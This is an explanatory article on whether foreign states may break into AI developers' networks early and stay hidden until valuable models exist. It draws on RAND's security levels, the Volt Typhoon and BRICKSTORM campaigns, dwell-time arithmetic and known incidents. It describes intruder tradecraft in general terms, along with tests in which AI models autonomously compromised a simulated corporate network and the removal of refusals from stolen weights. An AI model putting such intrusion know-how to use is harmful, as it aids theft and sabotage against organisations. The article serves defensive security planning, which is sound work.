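# Pre-positioned intrusions in AI developers' networks before valuable models exist

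## What is a pre-positioned intrusion, and why might it matter to an AI developer?

A pre-positioned intrusion is a break-in to a computer network that an attacker keeps open for a purpose that will arise later. The attacker may steal and damage nothing for years. States are usually suspected, since few other attackers can afford to maintain access that earns them nothing in the meantime. In a prominent public warning, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners assessed that Chinese state hackers (the Volt Typhoon campaign) were seeking to "pre-position themselves on IT networks" so they could disrupt American infrastructure in a future crisis. The US standards institute, NIST, has a glossary entry for *advanced persistent threat* (APT), a term for skilled and well-funded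 attackers, that lists "positioning itself to carry out these objectives in the future" among their typical aims.

Pre-positioned intrusions are a particular concern for AI developers because several plan to strengthen security as their models become more dangerous. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, notes that these developers have published policies matching safety requirements, including security, to a model's capabilities and risks. This approach avoids expense and inconvenience while the models are fairly harmless, but it also leaves a period when the network is comparatively easy to enter and the model most worth stealing does not yet exist. If a state enters during that period and stays, it will already be inside the network when the developer adds stronger protection.

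"Valuable" is relative here, since the leading developers' current models are already worth stealing and the worry concerns the next large step up. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats a developer that is close to fully automating its own AI research as a primary case for the highest level of protection.

### An imagined intrusion

Suppose an AI developer has a few hundred staff and a model that its rivals could match within months. A foreign intelligence service writes to one of the engineers, posing as a conference organiser, and the engineer types a password into a fake login page. CISA, in a list of attackers' tactics, calls this step initial access. The service now has a foothold, which means any access an intruder holds inside a network, such as a stolen account, an implant (software hidden on a machine) or an altered device. It could also have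 gained a foothold without deceiving any employee. Many companies hire a managed service provider, an outside firm that runs IT systems for its clients and has administrative access to them, and breaking into that firm can give an intruder access to all of its clients. The intelligence service could also have altered software, hardware or a service that the developer obtains from others, which is called a supply-chain compromise.

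One engineer's account gives access to few systems, so the intruders study the network, collect more passwords and look for accounts with higher permissions. Each machine or account they take lets them reach another, a process called lateral movement. Where they can, they use valid accounts and the network's own administrative tools instead of malware. Defenders call this living off the land, and it makes the intruders hard to tell apart from staff doing their jobs.

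If the intruders held only the one account, a password change would end the operation. So they set up persistence, the ability to keep or regain access after reboots, password changes, patches or partial clean-ups. They might create an extra account or change a setting in the identity provider, which checks who a user is and issues the tokens that other systems accept as proof. They then keep their activity to a minimum.

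Three years later the company trains a model that can do much of its own researchers' work. It puts the model in an enclave, a separately controlled part of the network with few connections, perhaps behind an air gap, meaning that it has no network connection to the outside. If nobody has noticed the intruders, their dwell time (the time between first entry and detection) has reached three years and is still growing. They now have a reason to act, but they must still get from the office network into the enclave and then take the model out. These two steps are the hardest in the scenario and the most open to doubt.

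### What there is to steal

A finished AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called model weights. Training sets the weights, which determine what the model can do, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

Copying a model's weights file transfers most of the model's value because nearly all of the expense comes before the file exists. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, on top of the data and unpublished methods. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). These are 2024 figures for models long since overtaken, but a thief cares about the gap between the two costs. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led the RAND study, explained that a thief who runs the model on private machines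 escapes the developer's monitoring and can train away the refusals the developer built in. The thief still needs computing hardware, some machine-learning skill and the model's architecture (its internal layout), which the weights may partly reveal. Nevo called these "fairly small potatoes" compared with the cost of producing the weights.

A stolen model becomes less useful for economic or military competition as better models appear, though Nevo thought a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where they would otherwise have been. The model's age matters much less for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its maker has built a better one.

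The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, and their size helps developers protect them. An unusual outward flow of data may be noticed, and a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth can make copying very slow. Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods, code and know-how for training better models, lack this protection because they are much smaller, and some can be explained in a short conversation.

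### RAND's five security levels

Most writers on the subject rate how well a developer protects its weights using a scale from that 2024 RAND study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, corresponds to an attacker of a given size. The table gives RAND's definitions. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces them and extends them from weights to algorithmic secrets.

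| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough scale of the operation | Access at the outset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | None |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | None |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates; insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have far less money and skill | None for outsiders; substantial for insiders |
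| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Not specified |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | State-level "infrastructure and access developed over decades" |

The higher security levels offer weaker assurances. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would hold against everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state operations. In an undated talk called *Security*, a speaker estimated that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3.

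The last column is the most relevant to pre-positioning. The scale grades attackers mainly by their people, time and money, and the outsiders in its lower rows start with no access, so it doesn't account for someone who got in three years ago. A state can use a modest team to break into a company that is still at SL2 and remain inside when the company reaches SL4. By then, the same team would probably fail to break in from outside. Attackers therefore have a reason to break in early, when it takes fewer resources.

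RAND partly allows for this. It wrote that developers at SL3 must assume attackers have unexpected access, and its measures for that level include frequent compromise assessment, which means searching the network for signs of a past or present intrusion. At SL4 the search becomes continuous on every device with access. A developer that moves up the levels as RAND intends would therefore look for the intruder at some point, but might not find one.

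### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the case for worrying goes like this:

1. States enter some networks well before they need what is in them.
2. Their access lasts until they need it, or what they took with it stays useful.
3. From that access they can reach systems the target builds later.
4. Removing them is hard, and so is confirming that they have gone.
5. So a developer that adds strong security only when a model becomes valuable may enclose an intruder along with the model.

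Each of the four premises can be false even if the others are true. The evidence for premise 1 comes largely from targets such as power and water systems, where the attacker's goal is disruption and the target already exists. A utility's network will be much the same in a crisis as it is today, but an AI developer's future training cluster may not yet have a site. States may also have been slow to recognize AI's importance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote one of the most alarmed texts on this subject, the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, but even he thought that the Chinese government was probably not yet convinced of AI's importance and so was not yet making its most extreme efforts.

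Premise 2 fails if intruders lose access over time. Engineers leave and their accounts close, laptops go to recycling, and a company that doubles in size every year replaces much of its network even if it isn't trying to remove intruders. RAND wrote that most APTs "persist for years before discovery", but the study it cited measured how long unknown software flaws survive, not how long intruders do.

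A developer can do most about the third premise, by building the new system from clean hardware with new accounts and no connection to the old network. But people still have to bring in code and data, and an intruder in the office network may be able to tamper with what they bring. The fourth premise fails if the developer can carry out a full eviction, which removes all of an intruder's access, including any means of returning, and can be confident that it worked.

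The conclusion depends on all four premises, so it is less likely to be true than any one of them. As an illustration, if each premise had a 70 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. The actual premises are not independent, because a service skilled enough to get in early is also more likely to stay hidden and to survive a clean-up. This makes the combined probability higher than the calculation suggests.

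A weaker claim, that early access makes later theft easier, requires only premise 1 and the less demanding half of premise 2, that something the intruders took is still useful. On the same made-up odds, the probability of both is at least 49 per cent. Even if the developer finds the intruders after a year and removes every trace of them, the intruders still know who administers which systems, which suppliers the company trusts, how its code fits together and perhaps what the new cluster will look like. RAND made the related point that, for state attackers with large existing investments, the marginal cost of one more attack is far below the cost of mounting it from nothing.

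The weaker version of the argument also proves less. It implies that the attacker has a head start, which a developer may be able to withstand if its new defences assume a patient and well-informed opponent. Only the full argument implies that the attacker could beat the new defences on the day they are installed.

### Security takes years to build

The best-known calls for AI developers to act early are based on a different concern, that defenses take a long time to build. Most of the urgent measures RAND recommended, such as cutting the number of people who can read the weights and keeping all copies on a few monitored systems, seemed feasible within about a year. But the measures needed against the most capable states "may take significant time (e.g., five years)", so RAND advised starting on them soon. These include physical limits on bandwidth, special hardware that lets people use a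 model without being able to copy it, and completely isolated networks for training and research.

Aschenbrenner made the same case more forcefully. Weight security "probably takes many years of lead times", he wrote, because it needs new hardware, redesigned clusters, and cycles of trial and correction. He added that algorithmic secrets need the highest protection years before weights do. In his view, losing GPT-4's weights would not have mattered much, since better models were coming. The methods behind those models mattered more, and researchers were developing them in 2024 in offices with ordinary start-up security. If the methods were stolen, the developers could not take them back.

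Aschenbrenner starts from an estimate that better algorithms make training about 3.2 times (half an order of magnitude) more efficient each year. At that rate, two years of secrets would be worth as much as a tenfold larger computing cluster, and four years as much as a hundredfold larger one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a similar rate: the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of nearly threefold a year. Aschenbrenner's ranking of secrets above weights is more contestable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some methods keep their advantage for only weeks, and that a thief without enough chips, data and engineers may struggle to use them. They also think a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its secrets at level 2 if it judges the weights to be the more likely target.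 Aschenbrenner also predicted in June 2024 that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has ended, but the forecast is hard to check because stolen ideas leave so little trace.

Later writers also stress how long strong security takes to build. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo writes that if national security depended tomorrow on protecting these systems from hostile states, the United States would still be "years away" from being able to do it. Nevo proposes building the option of SL5 in advance and using it if needed. The plan includes prototype facilities that could serve as emergency shelter for a model whose importance becomes clear only after training. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to, and warn that facilities, hardware and organisational skills "cannot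 be retrofitted on short notice".

None of this shows that anyone has broken in. RAND's instruction to assume unexpected access is a rule for designing defences, not a finding about any company. *Situational Awareness* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen saying that American AI labs are already "fully penetrated", but he offers that as an assumption. The possibility of an existing intruder is also a separate problem from the time it takes to build security. Security would take years to build even at a developer whose network had never held an intruder, and a competent team might find and evict an existing intruder in a month. Long construction times are a reason to spend early on buildings and hardware, while a possible intruder is a reason to search the present network and be careful about what passes from it into the new one.

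The two claims are connected in one respect. Plans like Nevo's and the task force's call for preparing strong security early and switching it on late, and until then the developer keeps working in its ordinary network. If a secure cluster takes five years to build, an intruder already in that network has five years to read the drawings, learn the suppliers' names and see who will hold the keys.

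## Do states break in years before they need the access, and does the access last?

Most of the public evidence that states break in early comes from Volt Typhoon, the Chinese campaign against American infrastructure. CISA and its partners confirmed in a February 2024 advisory that the campaign had breached several organisations that run communications, energy, transport and water systems, including some in Guam. At some of these organisations, investigators saw signs that the intruders had kept their access for at least five years.

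### How Volt Typhoon gets in and stays

The intruders first study an organisation from outside, including its network layout and the people who run the network. They usually enter through a flaw in a device that faces the internet, such as a firewall, a router or the equipment that lets staff connect from home. The manufacturer may have published a fix that the victim hasn't installed, or may not know about the flaw. In one case, the intruders probably entered through an unpatched firewall that held the details of a powerful administrator account.

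With an administrator's account, the group can reach the server that holds the directory of everyone's accounts. It copies the directory and works out the passwords on its own machines, where the victim can't see it. According to the agencies, the group then keeps its access mainly by logging in with real users' accounts, and it rarely uses malware once it is inside. It deletes selected log entries, and in some cases it may have kept to the victim's working hours so that its log-ins looked normal.

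Stolen passwords go out of date, so the intruders return for new ones. At one victim they probably copied the directory from three different servers over four years, and at another they took it twice in nine months. The agencies saw the group go back to the same organisations, often over several years, to check its access and improve it. Five years of access could therefore come from a single foothold that survived or from regular upkeep, and an investigator who arrived at the end would see no difference.

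The US agencies inferred "with high confidence" from the group's behaviour that it wanted to be able to disrupt operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and switches. Spies normally take documents, but after getting hold of accounts these intruders did little except explore, and security companies that had watched them reported that they weren't removing data. Some of the victims were small organisations that matter mainly because of whom they supply or where they are. The intruders also tried to reach operational technology, and in one confirmed case they reached a control system and could have moved on to a second.

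This inference is reasonable but indirect, because the agencies were judging intentions from behaviour. More than a year later, a CISA official acknowledged in CyberScoop's *Feds still trying to crack Volt Typhoon hackers' intentions, goals* that analysts were still working out what the group had intended. China denies involvement, but the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials at a secret meeting in December 2024 had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. Their remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", according to the Journal's article as quoted in Bruce Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, but most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission.

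### One utility's 300 days

The best-documented victim is the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a small public utility serving two Massachusetts towns. WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon’s Breach* (2025), a summary by the American water industry's security group, reports that the intruders had been in the utility's systems since February 2023 and that the utility noticed them just before Thanksgiving that November. They had exploited a firewall flaw that was already a year old. When the intrusion came to light, the utility was already installing monitoring from Dragos, an industrial security company. It then sped up the work, as SecurityWeek reported in *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*.

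Dragos' *Hunting Active Threats in Littleton's Grid* (2025) describes the Littleton intruders as a sophisticated group that gathered information on the utility's operational technology. That fits preparation for sabotage, but it is also data collection, so the line between spying and pre-positioning is less clear than the 2024 advisory might suggest.

Accounts differ on how far the intruders got. Dragos described a persistent breach within the utility's critical systems. The research organisation MITRE, summarising an article in the magazine *Dark Reading*, credits the separation between the office and control networks with keeping the intruders out of the control network. Both accounts could be true, since a utility may keep plans and settings for its control equipment on office machines. If MITRE's version is right, the intruders spent roughly 300 days in the office network without crossing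 a boundary that an underfunded local utility had built.

### Did the campaign fail?

The hacking group Volt Typhoon wanted to stay hidden in critical infrastructure until it needed to disrupt something. In 2025, Kristina Walter, who ran the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center at the US National Security Agency (NSA), told a conference in New York that the hackers had "really failed", as reported in The Record's *NSA: Volt Typhoon was ‘not successful’ at persisting in critical infrastructure*. Government agencies and private companies found the group, learned how it used legitimate accounts, and taught other organisations to look for it. After the 2024 advisory, infrastructure owners told the government that they had found traces of the group too. Brett Leatherman of the FBI added that the publicity had forced the hackers to pull back and abandon methods they had relied on.

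Dragos reached nearly the opposite conclusion a few months later. Its chief executive, Rob Lee, said that Volt Typhoon had remained "very active" through 2025 and was still embedding itself in American infrastructure, and that there were compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries that "we will never find". According to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*, Lee's reasoning was that many water utilities will probably never have the skills to find and remove these intruders, though several of the largest electricity companies do. Dragos had also identified a second group that breaks into utilities and hands the access to Volt Typhoon.

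Both speakers had an interest in the views they gave. Walter was describing an NSA success and wanted Chinese agencies to think that exposure would hurt them. Walter also gave no figures for how many footholds the agencies had removed. Dragos sells the monitoring that Lee thinks utilities lack. But the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Walter was judging a whole campaign, which needed secrecy across many networks at once and had lost it, while Lee was talking about individual sites, some of which can stay compromised after the campaign is widely known.

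Lee's measure is more relevant to an AI developer, because a thief needs only one network. Even if Walter is right that the campaign failed, the intruders had apparently kept their access at some victims for years before the NSA, the FBI and private companies found them. Walter's remarks do support the idea that discovery at one victim can endanger the intruders' access at all the others. A state that uses the same methods against AI developers and power companies may lose its access to both at once.

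### Waiting to sabotage and waiting to steal

The methods would carry over fairly easily to an AI developer. AI companies also have firewalls, remote-access equipment and account directories, and an intruder using an administrator's account looks as ordinary there as in a water utility. Volt Typhoon also shows that a state will maintain access for an event that may never happen, such as a war over Taiwan, and the arrival of a much more capable model is at least as foreseeable as that.

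A saboteur needs access when a crisis comes, so access that lapsed the week before is useless. A thief can steal a model at any time between its completion and its replacement by a better one, and has to succeed only once, so gaps in access matter less. The final step is harder for the thief, who must still get terabytes of data out of the developer's network, whereas a saboteur no longer needs to stay hidden once the attack takes effect.

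An AI developer also has plenty to steal from the first day, so intruders there would have less reason to stay as quiet as Volt Typhoon did. Stolen code and email can justify an operation while the intruders wait for something more valuable, but each theft gives defenders another chance to notice them. Long-running thefts from technology companies are therefore probably a better guide to what an AI developer faces than break-ins at utilities.

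Nortel, a Canadian maker of telephone and network equipment, is an early example. In February 2012 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers who appeared to be working from China had been in its network since at least 2000. They used seven passwords stolen from senior executives, including the chief executive, and took technical papers, research reports, business plans and staff email. Nortel discovered the break-in in 2004. According to Brian Shields, a former employee who led the internal investigation, the company did little more than change the passwords, and the intrusion lasted nearly a decade. The public account depends heavily on Shields, and few large companies today would do so little in response. Still, the intruders didn't need to know in 2000 which of Nortel's later products would matter, because they could take each one's documents as engineers wrote them.

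### BRICKSTORM

A more recent campaign reached companies that resemble AI developers and their suppliers. In *Another BRICKSTORM*, Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) described intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, had been investigating since March 2025. The victims were mostly law firms, technology companies, outsourcing companies and providers of software that customers use over the internet (software as a service). BRICKSTORM is the main backdoor (a hidden program that lets an intruder in) that investigators found. Yoder and colleagues attribute the campaign to a cluster of hackers with suspected links to China.

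The intruders went undetected for 393 days on average, largely because they put the backdoor on network appliances and on the servers that manage a company's virtual machines. Ordinary security software doesn't run on many of these devices, and security teams often lack a complete list of them. The intruders typically worked through one compromised device and kept two or more others in reserve.

They used this access to read the email of selected people, including some developers and system administrators, and in several cases they downloaded whole code repositories. Yoder and colleagues think such victims are valuable beyond ordinary espionage, because stolen code can help the attackers find unknown flaws in a product and a software provider's systems can lead to its customers. The campaign was partly pre-positioning in the sense that some of what the intruders took would be useful only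 in later attacks on other companies.

One copy of the backdoor had a timer that kept it from contacting its operators until a fixed date months in the future. The intruders installed this copy after the victim had begun investigating them, evidently hoping to outlast the investigation.

The 393-day figure is a mean, so a few very long intrusions could have pulled it up, and Yoder and colleagues didn't publish the individual durations. In many cases the intruders had been inside for longer than the company kept its logs, so investigators could no longer see how they had entered. In several others the intruders had removed the backdoor themselves, and investigators found it only by examining old backups. If a company had no such backups, the same intrusion could have gone undetected and uncounted.

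### Why dwell-time figures mislead

The best-known industry figure is far below 393 days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a global median dwell time of 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for cyber espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had got themselves hired under false identities. The overall figure is so low partly because it includes ransomware gangs, who want the victim to know about them soon. The espionage median is therefore more useful to a company worried about a patient state.

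Even that figure covers only detected intrusions. Suppose 100 state intrusions begin on the same day. Defenders find 40 after four months and another 20 after a year, and never find the remaining 40. The median dwell time of the detected intrusions is four months, and it would be the same whether 4 or 4,000 others went undetected. Measuring the 60 detected cases more carefully would not show how many others there were or how long they lasted.

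Very long intrusions are also under-represented because recent ones haven't had time to reach their full length. An intrusion that started in 2024 and will last six years can't appear as a six-year case until 2030. This especially limits the evidence from young AI companies, since no intruder can have been in a network for longer than the network has existed.

The median can rise because defenders are finding more of the long intrusions. Mandiant attributed much of the latest increase to a group of attackers who hide for long periods on network devices that produce few security records. It had responded to enough of those cases to raise the global median. Had defenders missed them, the median would have been lower and the networks less safe. The rise could also mean that attackers are getting better at hiding, which is how Kutscher reads it, and we can't tell from the median alone which explanation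 matters more.

Victims also often depend on outsiders to discover intrusions. The victim found the first evidence itself in only 52 per cent of the 2025 investigations, up from 43 per cent in 2024. The NSA's director told The Cipher Brief that even his agency hadn't seen the Salt Typhoon intrusions into American phone companies until Microsoft alerted it. If an AI developer has never received such a warning, that is fairly weak evidence that no one has broken into its network.

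### Losing access and getting it back

A simple calculation helps show how much early access is worth, though its numbers are illustrative and not estimates for any real company. Suppose intruders lose their access at a constant rate of *m* times a year, however long they have been inside. The probability that they keep it for *T* years without a break is then e^(−*mT*), and their average stay is 1/*m* years.

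An average stay of 393 days gives *m* = 365/393, or about 0.93 a year. On these assumptions, an intruder who enters a developer's network three years before the valuable model is finished has a chance of e^(−2.79), or about 6 per cent, of still having the original access by then.

But the intruder can break in again. Suppose that, whenever the intruders are outside, they get back in at a rate of *r* = 2 a year, so that they spend six months outside on average. Over a long period, losses and re-entries must balance. If *p* is the share of time they spend inside, then *pm* = (1 − *p*)*r*, and so

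*p* = *r*/(*r* + *m*) = 2/2.93 ≈ 0.68.

The intruders have access about 68 per cent of the time, in stays of about 13 months separated by absences of about six months. When the model is finished, they are roughly eleven times as likely to be inside the network as they would be if they had relied on their first foothold alone.

The table repeats the calculation for a shorter and a longer average stay. The first row uses a mean of 176 days, derived from the 122-day espionage median by assuming that intruders lose access at a constant rate. The last row uses an average of five years, although the Volt Typhoon investigators reported that length only for some victims.

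| Average stay | First foothold lasts three years | Share of time inside, re-entry after six months on average | Share of time inside, re-entry after two years on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 176 days | 0.2% | 49% | 19% |
| 393 days | 6% | 68% | 35% |
| Five years | 55% | 91% | 71% |

For the two shorter stays, the ability to return matters far more than whether the first foothold survives. This fits Volt Typhoon's practice of collecting fresh passwords from its victims every year or so. It also weakens one objection to the argument for worrying. Ordinary staff turnover and equipment replacement will remove many footholds, but that gives little protection if the intruder can easily acquire others.

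The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that footholds are lost at a constant rate. Some are on closely watched laptops and others are on forgotten devices, and those that survive the first year are mostly on forgotten devices. Suppose that half of all footholds last 100 days on average and the other half average 686. The overall mean is still 393 days, but the chance of surviving three years rises from 6 to about 10 per cent. The 393-day figure also comes from detected intrusions, so the true average could be longer. Nobody has published a re-entry rate.

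Developers tighten security largely to lower the re-entry rate, so *r* won't stay the same either. Suppose the new defences block every new intrusion, so that *r* drops to zero overnight, but do nothing extra to find intruders already inside. The chance that intruders are in the network is then 68 per cent on the first day, 54 per cent after three months and 27 per cent after a year. A developer that moves its best model into the network in the first week takes a much larger risk than one that waits, or one that raises *m* by hunting for intruders.

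### Does AI make waiting unnecessary?

If breaking in becomes easy enough, a state might not need to keep a foothold. It could wait until the model exists and then attack. Recent AI systems make this a serious possibility.

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. It reports that the two OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy without human help in every run that finished. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for attackers to practise on. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it contained no weakness that the designers had planted for a model to find. Only in April, AISI had reported that a model had completed a much easier range, a small and weakly defended network, for the first time.

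Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute and a security company, SpecterOps, spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The still older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen a model do in its ranges before.

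RAND's scale allots $10,000 and several weeks to an attacker at SL2, but the runs don't show that $168 is enough to break into a company at that level. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the attacker a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A state could avoid such safeguards by using its own model or one whose weights are public. The absence of defenders matters more here, because a state thief has to go unnoticed as well as get in.

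The results were less lopsided when the AI security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware in September. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, but on none in the top category, "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol had managed only 14 to 17 per cent in the three lower categories. These results predate GPT-6.2 Astra, so they may already understate what models can do.

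Attackers outside the laboratory are also using AI. Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency added that the weaknesses involved were all familiar. The main changes were in speed, scale, persistence and cost.

In the arithmetic above, easier attacks mean a higher *r*. If intruders could get back in within a month on average, they would be inside about 93 per cent of the time even with stays of only 393 days, and the length of each stay would hardly matter. This helps a thief more than a saboteur. A thief loses little by spending a few days breaking in if the model will stay valuable for months, but that delay might be too long for a saboteur in the first hours of a war. So if an AI developer's network remains fairly ordinary, easier break-ins reduce intruders'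 need to wait inside. They also make an old intruder a smaller part of the danger, because a new one could arrive in the same week.

One reason to break in early is that AI also helps defenders find flaws. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that the NCSC's chief executive said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. A secret flaw that an attacker knows of today may be fixed by next year, so the attacker has a reason to use it now to gain access that a software update won't remove, such as a stolen administrator account.

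AISI wrote in July 2026 that the attack chains in its ranges begin after the attacker has gained initial access to the network. If Zero Energy shares that design, its results mainly concern the steps after entry. Those steps used to take skilled people weeks or months. If a model can do them in a day, almost any foothold becomes useful, even a junior employee's account that a human team would have thought too limited to be worth using. That would make early footholds more attractive, as long as initial access stays difficult to get.

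Finally, the advantage of breaking in early depends on whether the developer's plan to tighten security works. If it does, *r* falls close to zero and the only intruders left to worry about are those who broke in beforehand. If it doesn't, the state can break in later and had no need to hurry. A state deciding today can't know whether the plan will work, but being locked out would be much worse for it than the effort of keeping a foothold in the meantime.

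## Is there evidence that AI developers are already penetrated?

No well-documented public case shows a state keeping a foothold in a leading AI developer's network for years. The known incidents are a hacked discussion forum, a failed phishing campaign, a Google engineer's theft of files, and a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room that prosecutors blame on another engineer. Some people who know the industry well still think states have already penetrated AI developers. The developers have been hiring former intelligence officers to keep spies out.

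### Known cases

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their latest work. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker took details about the design of the company's technology but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. OpenAI came to this view without a police investigation, though it may well be right. How long the hacker had access isn't public.

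OpenAI disclosed in October 2024 that a group it suspected was based in China had sent phishing emails to its staff. The group posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached malware. OpenAI said its security systems blocked the emails before they reached work inboxes, so the group apparently gained no access.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took far more than either of these. When prosecutors charged Ding in 2024, the US Department of Justice said Ding had taken over 500 confidential files containing AI trade secrets. A Chinese technology company had been paying Ding $14,800 a month since June 2022, according to the indictment as reported in WRAL's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing AI Secrets for Chinese Firm*. Ding also told investors in Beijing that a new start-up only had to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Ding copied the files over about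 a year without needing to hack Google, since Ding had a Google account and a job that justified using it. Feith told a US House committee in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* that a jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and trade-secret theft involving more than 2,000 pages.

Under American law, economic espionage means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. It doesn't require orders from an intelligence service, and prosecutors said Ding was trying to get rich. The verdict therefore links the theft to the Chinese state's interests but doesn't show that the state planned it.

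The OpenAI bugging case may involve a government more directly, but no court has tried it yet. Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, and determined that it had been there for about two days. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) identifies the suspect as an engineer who joined in July 2025 and had no permission to attend meetings in that room. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that security footage shows the engineer planting a device on 5 October, after OpenAI found the first one.

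Prosecutors also allege that the engineer uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). They say a Saudi military official bought the family's plane tickets home (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*). The engineer has pleaded not guilty and is out on a $1 million bond, which prosecutors asked the court on 25 November to revoke. The original charge is illegal recording, not spying for Saudi Arabia. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's report on the arrest.

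If the allegations are true, OpenAI found the first recorder within days but had employed the person who planted it for more than a year. An employee doesn't need hackers' tricks for keeping access, because the job provides it. Employees can also cross boundaries that would stop an implant. When a developer sets up an isolated project, it will staff it with engineers it already trusts, and one of them could be working for a foreign government.

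There are more known intrusions if "AI developer" covers the whole of a large technology company. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, includes among its examples Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign in which Chinese hackers stole intellectual property from American technology companies, including Google. Chinese state hackers later obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key that gave them access to customers' cloud data. Both were serious state intrusions, but neither is known to have given the hackers years of access to AI research.

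Nvidia, which supplies most developers' chips, had its own scandal in November 2026. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that its chief executive lost the job after admitting an affair with a business executive whom American officials believe Chinese intelligence had recruited. Nvidia's board doesn't think any secrets were compromised, and China denies the spying.

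### What insiders believe

The boldest public claim comes from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. Harris and Harris (2025) write in *America's Superintelligence Project* that "[a]ll of our frontier labs are almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party). They add that other powers have probably penetrated the labs too.

Harris and Harris spent a year on the work and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, former state hackers, and researchers and executives at leading AI companies. They kept many of the people they quote anonymous and blacked out parts of the public version. They had good reasons, since sources could lose their jobs and details of unfixed weaknesses would help attackers. But outsiders can't tell whether the missing passages contain evidence of break-ins or only more opinions.

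The published quotations are more cautious than the claim that AI developers are already penetrated. One researcher recalled colleagues joking that theirs was the leading Chinese AI lab because "probably" all of their work was being spied on. A former Pentagon technology official spoke of how compromised one company "might be". A former OpenAI researcher thought the company's leaders knew that China had "probably penetrated them", but said this was a guess about their thinking.

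During an earlier investigation, which ended in early 2024, company insiders told Gladstone that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. If true, this would show that states had got into developers' networks, but Harris and Harris repeat the allegation without naming a model, company or date. Their footnote of public evidence includes the phishing of OpenAI staff, the Google theft, the Microsoft key and intrusions at broadband providers, none of which is a lasting foothold in a frontier developer's network.

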